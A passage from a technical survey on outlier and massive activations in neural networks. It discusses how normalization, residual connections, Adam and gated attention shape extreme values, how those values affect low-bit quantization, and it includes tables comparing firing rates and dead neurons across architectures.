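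This rescaling may not be indispensable. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained models that predicted text just as well without the usual normalization layers. These models had weaker residual branches and normalized the queries and keys inside attention, which kept training stable. Dynamic Tanh may therefore have failed because nothing took over normalization's other functions. He, Noci and colleagues also found outliers with every standard normalization they tried, including one with no trainable gain, so the gains can't be the sole cause of outliers.

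Residual connections are another possible explanation. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, point out that mixing many independent coordinates makes their distribution more normal, while a residual connection passes each old value on. If 768 independent coordinates each have an excess kurtosis of 8, their equally weighted sum has an excess kurtosis of about 0.01. If a layer instead adds to each coordinate an independent, normally distributed update with a tenth of its variance, the coordinate's excess kurtosis is still about 6.6.

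The paper's Transformers without residual connections kept nearly normal activations, with a small loss of performance. They also needed a special initialization and optimizers other than Adam, and both matter according to the paper's analysis. VGG-16 has no residual connections and still has heavy tails, so residual connections can't be the only source of extreme values in neural networks.

These explanations fit together fairly well. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear within a single layer and stay almost constant until layer 30. An MLP block creates them, as Mao and colleagues describe, and the residual connections carry them forward. Attention and normalization explain why training would favour such values. Adam also contributes, as the comparison with OrthoAdam showed.

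### Training with smaller extremes

Extreme values make activations harder to store with few bits, so engineers want to avoid them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that Gemma 3's activations exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold. He and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model in the usual way, and rounding its weights and activations to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 16.0 to 63.4.

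Changing the architecture can prevent much of this without giving up Adam. He et al. kept AdamW and replaced only the standard Transformer layers with their own version, which lacks the usual normalization. Both models had 1.2 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 13.9. To measure outliers, the researchers computed each coordinate's typical size over many tokens, then the kurtosis of these sizes. The kurtosis stayed at about 20 or below in the new model and was up to 10,000 times higher in the standard one.

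Qiu and colleagues kept normalization but gave the model another way to rescale its activations. They added trainable gates to the attention output (gated attention) and after each RMS normalization (GatedNorm). All the models below have 2 billion parameters and the same peak learning rate.

| Model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
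| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm and a sigmoid gate in the MLP blocks | 280 | 1.948 |

With both kinds of gate, the largest activation falls by 93 percent and the loss improves slightly. A cap of 10 made training fail in the standard model but did little harm once attention had gates (fourth row). This supports the view that outliers serve a function that gates can take over. Smaller outliers should make lists of the strongest activations less misleading, but they don't by themselves make hidden neurons more selective.

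### Firing rates, extremes and dead neurons compared

The figures for extremes come from preactivations in the fully connected and convolutional networks but from the residual stream in Transformers, so they can't be ranked against each other. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Network | State | Firing rate | Extremes | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no batch normalization | Untrained | 50% on average, but always on or always off at layer 50 | Roughly normal | Many at layer 50 |
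| Fully connected, batch normalization | Untrained | About 50% for most neurons | Roughly normal | Few |
| Standalone MLP | Trained | Lower in wider networks (MNIST) | — | About 180 of 250 seemed inactive in one layer (CIFAR-10) |
| Convolutional network | Trained | Above 10% in every layer (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) | Beyond 7 standard deviations in every layer (VGG-16) | Some channels without batch normalization |
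| Transformer with ReLU | Untrained | About 50% (T5) | — | — |
| Transformer with ReLU | Trained | 2.7% (T5), 6.3% (ViT-B/16) | Outlier coordinates (OPT) | None in one T5 block, over 70% in some OPT layers |
| Transformer with gated neurons | Trained | Depends on the threshold | About 10,000 times the median (LLaMA2-7B) | Depends on the threshold |
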